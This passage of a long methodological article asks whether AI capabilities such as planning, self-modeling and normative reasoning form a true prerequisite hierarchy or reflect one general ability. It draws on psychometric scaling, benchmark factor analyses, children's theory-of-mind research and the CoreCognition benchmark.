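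This looks like strong evidence that normative reasoning requires planning, but one should also check the lower right corner, where a model would be good at planning but poor at normative reasoning. *Chapter 4 Data analysis*, from an online guide to the method, notes that researchers can examine any corner this way. That corner is almost as empty, with an effect size of 0.56, so by the same reasoning planning would require normative reasoning.

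A significance test doesn't help. According to ERIM's *Chapter 6 NCA's statistics*, the method's own test estimates how likely the observed effect would be if the two variables were unrelated. The six models rank in the same order on both capability tests, and only one of the 720 ways to pair up their scores leaves either corner this empty, so the result is highly significant whichever capability is treated as the prerequisite. But this shows only that the scores rise together, which could happen because one capability requires the other or because something else raises both. The evidence for a one-way prerequisite would be more convincing if the upper left corner were empty and the lower right one contained plenty of models.

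The method is also very sensitive to single cases. A seventh model that scored 30 on planning and 95 on normative reasoning would reduce the first effect size from 0.58 to zero. That drop is appropriate if the scores are right, because the model would be a clear counterexample, but it would be misleading if a software fault caused the low planning score.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long drawn conclusions from single cases, and one patient can be enough to cast doubt on a supposed prerequisite. In 1970, Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described K.F., a man with a brain injury who could repeat only about two spoken digits but whose long-term learning was normal. His case cast doubt on the view, common in the 1960s, that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory.

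After brain surgery in 1953, another patient, Henry Molaison, could repeat a string of digits normally but formed almost no lasting memories of new events. His pattern was the opposite of K.F.'s, and two such cases together are called a double dissociation. Molaison's case alone is consistent with short-term memory being a prerequisite for long-term memory. But it ruled out the explanation that K.F. did better on the long-term tests because they were easier. If they had been, Molaison should also have done better on them than on the short-term tests.

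In the 40-model example, the 12 models that pass only on planning resemble Molaison's case, and the hierarchy predicts them. The two that pass only on self-modeling resemble K.F.'s case. If their results are real, the table contains a double dissociation between planning and self-modeling.

A double dissociation doesn't prove that two capabilities use separate machinery. In 1995, David Plaut showed that damaging different parts of a single neural network for reading could impair concrete words more than abstract ones, or the reverse. But a claim that one capability is a prerequisite for another is false if the higher one works without the lower one, however the system is built. Learning how the two capabilities interact inside one model requires interventions on that model, not just comparisons between models.

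Defenders of a prerequisite can respond by dividing the lower capability into parts. K.F. did better when he saw the items than when he heard them, and psychologists came to think of short-term memory as several systems, so he may have lost only one of them. Someone could likewise argue that a model that fails on planning still has the part of planning that self-modeling needs. Huang and colleagues' finding that planning tests measure two abilities gives this argument some support. But it is a new hypothesis, and researchers would need to test it by measuring that part of planning in new models.

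If even one of the two exceptions survives retesting on fresh items and in different formats, then self-modeling can work without planning, however many other models fit the usual order. That order could still be a useful guide. Even if both exceptions are real, 14 of the 16 models with self-modeling can plan, compared with 12 of the 24 without it. An evaluator who finds self-modeling in a new system would have good reason to expect planning too, but would still need to test for it.

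## Telling a hierarchy from one general ability

Even if every exception disappears on retesting, and every system that passes on self-modeling also passes on planning, self-modeling might not depend on planning. Anyone who can lift 60 kilograms can also lift 20, because both lifts take strength and the heavier one takes more. Tests of planning, self-modeling and normative reasoning might likewise all measure one general ability and differ only in how much of it they require. This is the main rival to the claim that the capabilities depend on one another.

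### How one ability imitates a hierarchy

In the Rasch model, the chance of passing a test depends only on the system's ability minus the test's difficulty. Suppose the tests of planning, self-modeling and normative reasoning have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2. A system with an ability of 0 has a 0.119 chance of failing the planning test and a 0.119 chance of passing the normative reasoning test. The chance that it does both is 0.119 × 0.119, or about 1.4%.

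| Ability | Passes planning | Passes self-modeling | Passes normative reasoning | Passes the hardest test, fails the easiest | Any forbidden pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 12% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| −2 | 50% | 12% | 2% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 0 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 0.2% | 2% |

If a study includes equal numbers of systems at these five levels, about 94% of them will fit the hierarchy. With errors counted by total score, reproducibility will be about 0.96 and scalability about 0.89. Loevinger's *H* will be about 0.83. These values meet the usual rules of thumb for a strong scale, even though none of the three capabilities is a prerequisite for another. The simulated data in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* also had one ability and no prerequisites.

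The pattern depends on the spacing of the difficulties. With difficulties of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the system with an ability of 0 would pass the hardest test and fail the easiest 14% of the time. So a researcher who chooses an easy planning benchmark and a hard ethics benchmark can produce most of the pattern expected from a hierarchy through that choice alone.

More precise tests make it harder to tell a hierarchy from one general ability. Suppose each test has 50 items of the same difficulty and a pass mark of half. The system with an ability of 0 gets about 12% of the hardest items right, so it practically never passes that test, and it practically never fails the easiest one. Nearly all the exceptions disappear, and the table becomes an almost perfect Guttman scale. Retesting on new items can show that an exception is real, but both explanations predict a lack of exceptions.

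### One scale for AI models

The rival explanation is plausible only if AI models' abilities rise and fall together. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, assumes something close to this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on 41 benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items, so each benchmark has a difficulty and a discrimination (here called the slope).

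They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, so the curve predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is much higher on the same scale, so a model that does well on it should nearly always do well on WinoGrande. A table of passes and fails would put the two in a cumulative order, even though few people would call WinoGrande's task, working out what pronouns refer to, a step toward research mathematics.

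The single number predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation between models on average. It also explained 85% of the variation in time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks with many steps, so general ability predicts at least one kind of agentic performance.

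Ho and colleagues don't think one number captures everything, and some of the index's prediction errors are systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Which of two benchmarks is harder can also depend on the value of the index. Epoch AI plots the expected score on each benchmark against the index, and some curves are much steeper than others, so they cross.

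Comparing how models rank on different benchmarks is a simpler way to see how closely abilities go together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One paragraph of the write-up swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) So a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

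Some of these correlations are based on only five models, and with so few, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or higher by chance about one time in nine. Epoch AI also warns that correlations are higher between benchmarks that cover many years, because a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicted 14 models' scores on four agentic benchmarks from at most a few hundred questions that need no tools or environment. The predictions had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the actual scores. The pool of questions included two planning tests, PlanBench and ACPBench, so planning and success as an agent probably go together. But the pool also included exam questions, coding and picture puzzles. To show that planning matters in particular, a study would have to find that planning questions predict agentic scores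 better than other questions of the same difficulty do.

### How many abilities?

Principal component analysis finds weighted sums of benchmark scores, called components, that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. If all benchmarks ranked and spaced the models identically, the first component would capture 100% of that variation. Factor analysis is similar but sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one benchmark. Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep. It keeps only those that capture more variation than would be expected from random data of the same size.

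*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to do this for language models. It analyzed the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks and found three abilities: comprehension, language modeling (predicting text) and reasoning. Together, these explained 82% of the variation in scores. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modeling, which is hard to explain with only one ability.

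This contradicts later work less than it seems to. The model fitted poorly, as one would expect with 29 cases, and the three factors were correlated with one another. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so the first principal component must explain at least 58% of the variance before any analysis divides it into factors.

Later studies found one dominant ability. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation in scores, and every listed benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second component was borderline statistically significant. It weighted agentic tasks, such as office work and computer use, positively, and vision tests and the hardest mathematics problems negatively. The title refers to this component because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

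Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even clearer general factor when they ran a factor analysis on 156 models' scores on 10 popular benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variation.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figures for such a varied set of tests. For 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, the first component captured 90% of the variance in scores. The equivalent figure in people is usually 40–60%.

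The "fall" in the title is less certain than the "rise". Krakauer compared seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 with seven released in the following six months, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. He takes this as a sign that developers had begun to specialize. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80%, and when models bunch near the top of a test, their scores on it correlate less with their other scores, even if their abilities are organized as before. A later figure of 64%, on four of the benchmarks, comes from only four models. Parallel analysis never supported a second component.

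### Why the studies disagree

The choice of benchmarks probably matters most. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers 23 cybersecurity tasks and 10 models, and its first component captures 95% of the variation. This is expected, since similar tasks should rank models similarly. By contrast, Wang and colleagues combined agent-safety benchmarks with capability measures for 18 models. When they used ranks instead of raw scores, the first component captured only 41% of the variation, and parallel analysis supported no components.

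| Study | Models | Tests | Largest component or factor | Number supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 language tasks | 33%, after dividing the variation among factors | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About 50% | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 popular benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 popular benchmarks | 90% | 1 |
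| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | 95% | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 | Agent-safety and capability scores | 41%, using ranks | 0 |

A study also can't find abilities that its tests don't measure. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) argues that the number of significant components is only a lower limit on the number of real abilities, and that *n* models can never reveal more than *n* − 1 of them. Haznitrama and colleagues may have found an ability that standard benchmarks miss. Models' scores on pattern-completion picture puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average scores on 11 of these benchmarks. But the study tested only ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

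Missing scores are another source of disagreement. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. This is reasonable, but it can hide specialization, because a model that is unusually weak on a missing benchmark gets a score typical of similar models. Krakauer instead used only models with all five scores, which left 19 of 39.

Release date raises the correlations between benchmarks whenever a sample covers several years. Krakauer estimated how much each score rose over time and subtracted that trend, which lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Models that score well for their release date on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on the others, so progress over time can't fully explain the correlations.

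### Is general ability just model size?

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so a general factor could mostly reflect size. Kearns (2025) tested this idea in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 reasoning tasks. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Model size, measured in parameters, explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

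Kearns then built a model that separates scale from capability. In this model, size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with an allowance for measurement error. It also transforms the scores to account for guessing and for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as models grow. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three main factors that replaced it had 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion caused by size.

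Two of the thesis's results count against this. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. A version that transformed the scores without controlling for size gave almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation broke up the dominant factor, not the control for size. The thesis is good evidence that size inflates the general factor and that the number of factors depends on how one treats the scores, but it is weak evidence that nothing general remains.

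Parameter count is also a crude measure of scale, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data. Some of the remaining correlation could therefore come from better training.

The three factors are ordered by difficulty, which makes them look a little like levels. The first rises in fairly small models and covers simple tasks such as counting objects. The second appears in larger models and covers logical deduction and sarcasm. The third appears mostly in the largest models and covers tasks with many steps, such as keeping track of objects as people swap them. But Kearns didn't test whether a model could have the third ability without the first, and describes the analysis as purely observational.

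### A hierarchy also imitates one ability

Prerequisites can produce a large general factor, so finding one doesn't rule them out. Suppose planning, self-modeling and normative reasoning form a strict hierarchy, and equal numbers of systems have none of them, the first, the first two, and all three. The pass rates are 75%, 50% and 25%. Self-modeling then has a correlation of 0.58 with each of the other two, which have a correlation of 0.33 with each other. The first component accounts for exactly two-thirds of the variation, similar to several of the real results.

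This example includes no general ability, but a researcher who saw only the 67% might well infer one, just as someone who saw only the earlier Guttman table might infer a hierarchy. We can't tell which explanation is right from how much the first component captures.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for more than a century. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that test scores correlate because of a general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that they might correlate because each test draws on many small processes, some of which are shared with other tests. Krakauer points out that one can accept the general factor as a summary of the scores without believing that any single ability causes them.

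### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the same benchmark correlations. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers can afford to provide them.

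If the capabilities all reflect one general ability, an agency level would be a mark on a single scale, like the heaviest weight someone can lift. A new system's level would be a good guide to what it can do, even if no capability were a prerequisite for another. But the order of the levels would depend on how hard the tests were. A simple ethics test could come before planning and a difficult one after it, so "planning comes before normative reasoning" would only reflect the choice of tests. Developers would also find it hard to raise one capability while holding another down.

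In the contingent world, the order would reflect only what developers had chosen to work on. An evaluator could use that order to guess what the next general-purpose chatbot can do, but couldn't rely on it to skip tests of a specialized system. AlphaGo is an extreme example of a specialized system, since it was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else.

Epoch AI leans slightly toward the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on agents that write software, and the resulting Claude models of 2024 and 2025 were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also pay for specialized training data in one industry after another, which would be odd if any good data improved everything. On the other side, early language models trained to predict ordinary web text went on to beat systems built for particular language tasks. The evidence doesn't settle the question, and it may well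 be that some abilities improve together while others need separate work.

The factor studies mostly cover knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, so they don't show whether self-modeling and normative reasoning belong to the same factor. MoReBench scores hardly correlate with scores on other benchmarks, which suggests that normative reasoning may be a separate factor. If it is, that would be evidence against the deep view, but planning could still be a prerequisite for normative reasoning if every model tested could already plan well enough.

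Some recent evidence favors treating agentic ability separately. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rates each AI model on four abilities instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. Using four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than using a single index. But the data included human test-takers, whose strengths differ greatly from those of AI models, so part of the improvement may come from them. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the analysis settled on one set of abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed 18 models differently on the agentic scale.

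The four-ability index is also compensatory, meaning a strong ability can make up for a weak one, so the index can't represent a prerequisite. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation didn't converge. With so little data, that failure is almost no evidence for or against prerequisites.

### Comparing models of equal ability

If one general ability drives all the scores, results on planning and normative reasoning should be unrelated among models with the same level of that ability. This property is called local independence, and it should not hold if one capability requires the other.

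Suppose there are 50 weak systems with a 10% chance of passing each of two tests, and 50 strong ones with a 90% chance. Within each group, the results on the two tests are unrelated. These are the numbers to expect, on average:

| | Pass only on normative reasoning | Expected if the tests were unrelated | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 systems | 9 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 50 weak systems | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
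| 50 strong systems | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The systems appear to form a strong scale when analyzed together, but the relationship disappears among systems of similar ability. If one capability were a strict prerequisite for another and the tests were accurate, *H* would be 1 in every group with enough variation to calculate it. Researchers should therefore check whether *H* falls toward 0 as they compare systems of increasingly similar ability.

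Telling a hierarchy from one general ability doesn't take an enormous sample if the models are well matched. Suppose 40 independent models have nearly the same general ability, 28 pass on planning and 12 pass on normative reasoning. If one general ability explains both results, about 3.6 of the 12 models that pass on normative reasoning should fail on planning. If all 12 pass on planning, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce that result in only about one in 180 samples. Finding 40 such models is the hard part, since so many models are related.

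To match models on general ability, a researcher needs a measure that leaves out the capabilities being tested. ECI isn't ideal because it includes agentic benchmarks, so controlling for it would also control for some of the planning ability whose effect the researcher wants to find. A better measure would be the same kind of index fitted to tests of factual knowledge, reading and other skills that don't involve long plans, self-reports or moral dilemmas.

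### Looking for what general ability leaves unexplained

A researcher with too few equally able models can use the whole sample and control for general ability statistically. For graded scores, the usual tool is a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two scores would correlate if general ability were constant:

partial correlation = (*r*<sub>PN</sub> − *r*<sub>PG</sub> × *r*<sub>NG</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>PG</sub>²) × (1 − *r*<sub>NG</sub>²))

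Suppose planning has a correlation of 0.80 with general ability, normative reasoning has a correlation of 0.70 with it, and the two have a correlation of 0.60 with each other. Their partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is only 0.09, so general ability explains nearly all of the relationship. If their correlation with each other were 0.75 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.44, and something besides general ability would have to connect them.

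Controlling for an imperfect measure of general ability removes too little of the correlation between two capabilities. Suppose one general ability accounts for the whole correlation, but a fifth of the variation in the index used to measure it is noise. With the same true correlations of 0.80 and 0.70, the partial correlation would be about 0.21 instead of 0. So a small partial correlation is weak evidence that one capability is a prerequisite for the other.

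Removing general ability from benchmark scores can also make capabilities appear to trade off even if they don't. Krakauer removed the first component from the five benchmarks and found that the ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which getting better at one kind of task makes a model worse at another. But the first component is a weighted sum of the same five scores. Because the weights are nearly equal here, each model's remainders must add up to almost zero, so if one is high, others must be low. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. A real trade-off could still exist, but the average is no evidence for it. Estimating general ability from separate tests avoids this problem.

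Another check is to vary the difficulty of the tests. A researcher could pair very easy questions about norms, such as whether a shop's rule against dogs applies to a poodle, with planning tasks that range from two steps to fifty. If one general ability determines performance on both, many models should pass the norms questions and fail all but the easiest planning tasks. If normative reasoning requires planning, models below some minimum level of planning ability should fail even the easy norms questions. Supporters of the hierarchy would have to say beforehand where that minimum lies and whether such simple questions count as normative reasoning.

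If a relationship between planning and normative reasoning remains after all these checks, one general ability isn't enough to explain it, but planning still may not be a prerequisite for normative reasoning. Models that reason at greater length might do better at both. The same AI judge might have scored both tests, or developers who work hard on one capability might also work hard on the other. To rule these out, researchers have to change a model's planning ability and test whether its normative reasoning changes too.

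## Comparing the order across populations

Before changing a model's abilities, researchers can more easily check whether the order holds among systems with a different history. The order should hold in all of them if it comes from real prerequisites, but it may not if it comes from a few developers' habits.

A test's items can have the same order of difficulty for weak and strong members of one population, which is called an invariant item ordering, and a different order in another population. Many children who grow up by the sea learn to swim before they learn to ride a bicycle, and many who grow up inland learn them in the opposite order. Someone who studied only one of these groups could find a nearly perfect Guttman scale and wrongly conclude that one skill requires the other.

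### A scale of children's theory of mind

Theory of mind is the everyday understanding that people act on what they want, know and believe. In 2004 the psychologists Henry Wellman and David Liu published a scale of five steps in how children acquire it:

1. **Diverse desires:** two people can want different things.
2. **Diverse beliefs:** two people can believe different things about the same situation, and either might be right.
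3. **Knowledge access:** someone who hasn't looked inside a drawer doesn't know what is in it.
4. **False belief:** someone who sees a closed candy box will expect candy, even if the child knows that it holds something else.
5. **Hidden emotion:** someone can feel sad and look happy.

Wellman and Liu gave seven tasks to 75 children, mostly aged 3 to 6, and kept five for the scale. The results of 80% of the children fit the order exactly, and reproducibility was 0.96. Wellman and Liu chose the five tasks after seeing the results, so this fit is weaker evidence than later studies that gave the same tasks to new children.

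Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter (2012), in *The Mind Behind the Message*, added a sixth step, sarcasm. In their story, a boy promises a sunny day for a picnic, it rains on the food, and a girl says, "It's a lovely day for a picnic." The child being tested has to explain why she said it. Of 68 typically developing Australian children, 59 fit the six-step order exactly. Reproducibility was 0.98, and an index that compares the fit with chance was 0.76, above its usual minimum of 0.50.

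Many of the older children passed all the easy tasks, which can make a scale look better than it is. Peterson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the four hardest tasks. The fit improved, with 65 of 68 children matching the order and an index of 0.89.

All six tasks have a similar format. Each contrasts what someone thinks or feels with reality or with another person's view, uses pictures or toy figures, and includes control questions to check that the child followed the story, so a child who fails one task and passes another probably isn't just confused by the instructions. Planning and ethics benchmarks for AI are much less alike in format.

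*Skalierung von "Theory of Mind"-Aufgaben*, a German replication with 107 children, found the same steps. But the children did better and fit the scale more closely when they got the tasks in order of difficulty, so the order of presentation can affect the evidence for a hierarchy. Researchers can easily avoid this with AI systems by giving each item in a fresh conversation.

Most of these studies tested each child once and compared children of different ages. *Longitudinal Theory of Mind (ToM) Development From Preschool to Adolescence* instead followed 107 children aged 3 to 13 over time and found that the six-step sequence also described how individual children progressed.

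### Steps that changed places

In *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* (2006), Wellman and other colleagues used the five-step scale to compare 140 children in Beijing with 135 English-speaking children in the United States and Australia. Most of the sequence was the same, but the Chinese children understood knowledge access before diverse beliefs.

In *Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development* (2011), Shahaeian, Peterson and colleagues predicted that children in Iran would show the same reversal. They reasoned that Iranian families, like Chinese ones, emphasize respecting elders, avoiding disputes and acquiring knowledge, so children hear less about differences of opinion. The results from 58 Iranian and 77 Australian children matched the prediction. The explanation might still be wrong, since the countries differ in many other ways, but the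 results support it more strongly than if it had been proposed afterwards.

The Iranian and Australian children mastered the steps at about the same overall rate but in different orders, so a total score of 2 meant different things in the two countries. An Australian child with that score typically understood diverse desires and diverse beliefs, while an Iranian child typically understood diverse desires and knowledge access. An agency level would also mean different things if AI systems from two countries, or two companies, acquired capabilities in different orders.

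Deaf children with hearing parents often start signing late and miss much of the family's talk about what people think and feel. Peterson and colleagues tested 31 such children, with an average age of 9.6. Their pass rates were close to those of hearing preschoolers about half their age: 52% against 43% on false belief, 19% against 22% on hidden emotion, and 3% against 4% on sarcasm. Yet 29 of the 31 fit the usual six-step order exactly. Missing out on conversation seems to delay the steps without changing their order. The evidence from Sweden fits that order slightly less well, because *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children* found no difference in difficulty between diverse beliefs and knowledge access.

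The 44 autistic children in the Australian study were delayed about as much as the deaf children, yet many passed the hidden-emotion task but failed the false-belief task. The numbers below follow from the pass rates and exceptions that Peterson and colleagues report.

| Group | Children | Pass only false belief | Pass only hidden emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typically developing | 68 | 15 | 1 |
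| Deaf | 31 | 10 | 0 |
| Autistic | 44 | 5 | 9 |

Nine autistic children broke the usual order, compared with one of the 99 others. This is good evidence that the usual order doesn't hold for autistic children. It is weaker evidence that they follow the opposite order, because a split of nine to five could easily arise by chance. But an earlier study (2005) found the same reversal in a separate sample, so the reversal may well be real.

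A researcher who combined the three groups would probably miss the autistic children's different pattern, because they make up less than a third of the sample. Among all 143 children, ten passed hidden emotion and failed false belief, compared with about 26 expected if the tasks were unrelated. This gives a Loevinger's *H* of 0.62 for the pair, which counts as strong.

Given these reversals, diverse beliefs and knowledge access seem to form a double dissociation, so neither is likely to be a prerequisite for the other. Likewise, if the nine autistic children's results are accurate, understanding hidden emotion doesn't require understanding false belief. But each child had only one task per step, so some of the nine may have understood false belief and still failed its task. The remaining order is partial, with diverse desires first, then diverse beliefs and knowledge access in either order,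 then false belief and hidden emotion in either order, then sarcasm. Even this order might reflect only how hard the tasks are.

### CoreCognition

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents CoreCognition, the largest test of whether AI systems follow a human order of development. The benchmark covers 12 abilities, arranged by the stages that the psychologist Jean Piaget believed children pass through in a fixed order.

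| Piaget's stage | Abilities in CoreCognition |
|---|---|
| Sensorimotor (infancy) | Seeing where one object ends and another begins; knowing that objects hold together, that they still exist when hidden, and that they don't change when they look different; grasping spatial layout |
| Concrete operational (middle childhood) | Intuitive physics; perspective taking (what others see); conservation (pouring water into a taller glass doesn't add any); hierarchical relations between categories |
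| Formal operational (adolescence) | Intentionality (what others want); mechanical reasoning; tool use |

The benchmark assigns no abilities to Piaget's preoperational stage, which falls between infancy and middle childhood, because Li and colleagues treat the stage as a transition.

The benchmark has 1,503 multiple-choice questions about images and videos, with more than 95 for each ability. For example, a video shows someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling them, and the model has to say where the ball is. Li and colleagues ran 230 models with 11 different prompts. They rotated the answer options so a model couldn't do well by always choosing the first one. They also had 20 people answer the questions online.

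Models did better on abilities that children acquire late than on those they acquire early. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 97% on tool use and 43% on perspective taking, while people scored 92% on both. It scored 85% on intentionality, where people scored 82%, but 53% on knowing that hidden objects still exist, where people scored 88%.

Averaging the reported scores within each stage shows that the human order isn't simply upside down in models.

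| Test-taker | Sensorimotor | Concrete operational | Formal operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 86% | 87% |
| o1 | 70% | 71% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 57% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% | 56% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67% | 59% | 88% |

Three of these four models did worst on the middle stage, not the earliest one. Within the earliest stage, GPT-4o matched people at seeing where objects end. So models do best on the three latest abilities, with no clear order among the other abilities.

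The table also shows that adults find the three stages about equally easy. The human order is based on the ages at which children acquire the abilities (the acquisition claim), while the model order is based on how well finished models score (the difficulty claim). These two orders can differ even within one population. A fairer comparison would use either children's scores at a given age or the order in which a model learns the abilities during training.

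Placing intentionality in the last stage is questionable too. Li and colleagues define it as seeing what others want, and 22 of the 23 Australian preschoolers in Peterson's study passed the diverse desires task. Infants of about a year can distinguish intentional actions from accidents. The CoreCognition questions may require more than these abilities, but if intentionality is an early ability, GPT-4o does well at one of the first things children learn about other people.

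### Do the later abilities build on the earlier ones?

Li and colleagues checked whether models that do well on early abilities also do well on later ones. Most correlations across stages were weak, many below 0.4. Knowing that hidden objects still exist, knowing that objects hold together, and understanding space had little relation to most later abilities. Perspective taking, conservation and intuitive physics were also only weakly related to abilities in other stages. But several late abilities correlated above 0.65 with each other. Li and colleagues conclude that models lack the "developmental scaffolding" that supports later abilities in people.

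Weak correlations don't rule out a prerequisite, because every model might have enough of the early ability for the later one to work. Models that seem to lack the early ability are better evidence. Many models scored over 95% on tool use but only 25% to 35% on perspective taking, about what guessing would achieve on questions with three or four options. Unless the questions are faulty, those models don't need visual perspective taking to answer questions about tools.

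Li and colleagues also compared the 12 abilities with 26 public benchmarks and nine broader abilities from SEED-Bench. Scores on all the abilities except perspective taking and intuitive physics predicted most of these results well. This complicates their conclusion, because early abilities predict performance on public benchmarks but are only weakly related to the later abilities in CoreCognition. Both could be true if general ability drives the public scores, or if the CoreCognition questions are too unusual or noisy to correlate with each other.

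Increasing model size improved performance less on seven of the nine early and middle abilities than on the late ones, and it made performance on perspective taking worse. The gap between late and early abilities would therefore look wider in a sample of large models than in one of small models. Describing the relevant concept before the question raised accuracy by over 6%, so some models had knowledge they didn't use unless prompted.

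The order also differs between individual models. LLaVA-NeXT-72B, an open model, scored lower on tool use (46%) than on knowing that hidden objects exist (61%), whereas GPT-4o scored higher on tool use (97%) than on hidden objects (53%).

In the published scores, seven of the 30 models listed individually appear to show an even larger reversal, but their scores may be in the wrong columns. These seven scored 55–83% on perspective taking and only 24–35% on intentionality, while the other 23 scored 25–55% and 52–88% respectively. Swapping the two columns would make the seven look like the rest. Li and colleagues also describe performance on intentionality as near the ceiling when they discuss reasoning models, a category that includes six of the seven. Someone should check the original data before treating these models as evidence that the order varies.

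### Concept hacking

A model could do well on tests of late abilities by recognizing familiar pictures. Photographs of hammers and nails are common online, and a model can learn that the two objects go together without understanding what a hammer does. The apparent order would then reflect which shortcuts the training data contained.

Li and colleagues tested for this with concept hacking, pairing 45 items with altered versions that ask the same question but have the opposite answer. Suppose a photograph shows a bridge that seems to narrow as it recedes, and the question is whether the bridge really gets narrower. The right answer is no. An altered picture might show a bridge that does get narrower, so a model that has merely learned to say "no" to such pictures would be wrong.

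| Original item | Altered item | How Li and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | The model has the concept |
| right | wrong | The model used a shortcut |
| wrong | right or wrong | The model lacks the concept |

A model that gets the original version wrong and the altered version right counts as lacking the concept, because a mistaken rule can produce the right answer by accident. A model that treats all distant things as smaller would be wrong about the ordinary bridge and right about the altered one.

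Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people, and almost none did equally well on both. Some did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, as expected if they relied on shortcuts. These included GPT-4o, several other large models and many smaller ones. Another large group did the reverse. A model's susceptibility to shortcuts had no simple relation to its size or overall CoreCognition score.

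This is good evidence that ordinary accuracy overstates what some models understand. It doesn't show whether shortcuts explain the order of the abilities, because 45 pairs spread over 12 abilities would leave an average of fewer than four for each. A test of the agency hierarchy would need many pairs for every capability. For normative reasoning, a pair could present the same promise twice, differing by one added fact, so that breaking the promise is right in one version and wrong in the other.

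CoreCognition also has limits that more pairs wouldn't fix. The models it tested date from early 2025 or before, and several of the best performers are now far behind the leading systems. Since every question uses an image or a video, a model may fail because it misreads the picture, just as a blind person might fail the test with the cups while knowing that hidden balls still exist. The benchmark doesn't cover normative reasoning or self-modeling, and its tool questions don't test long plans.

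### Are the easy failures gone?

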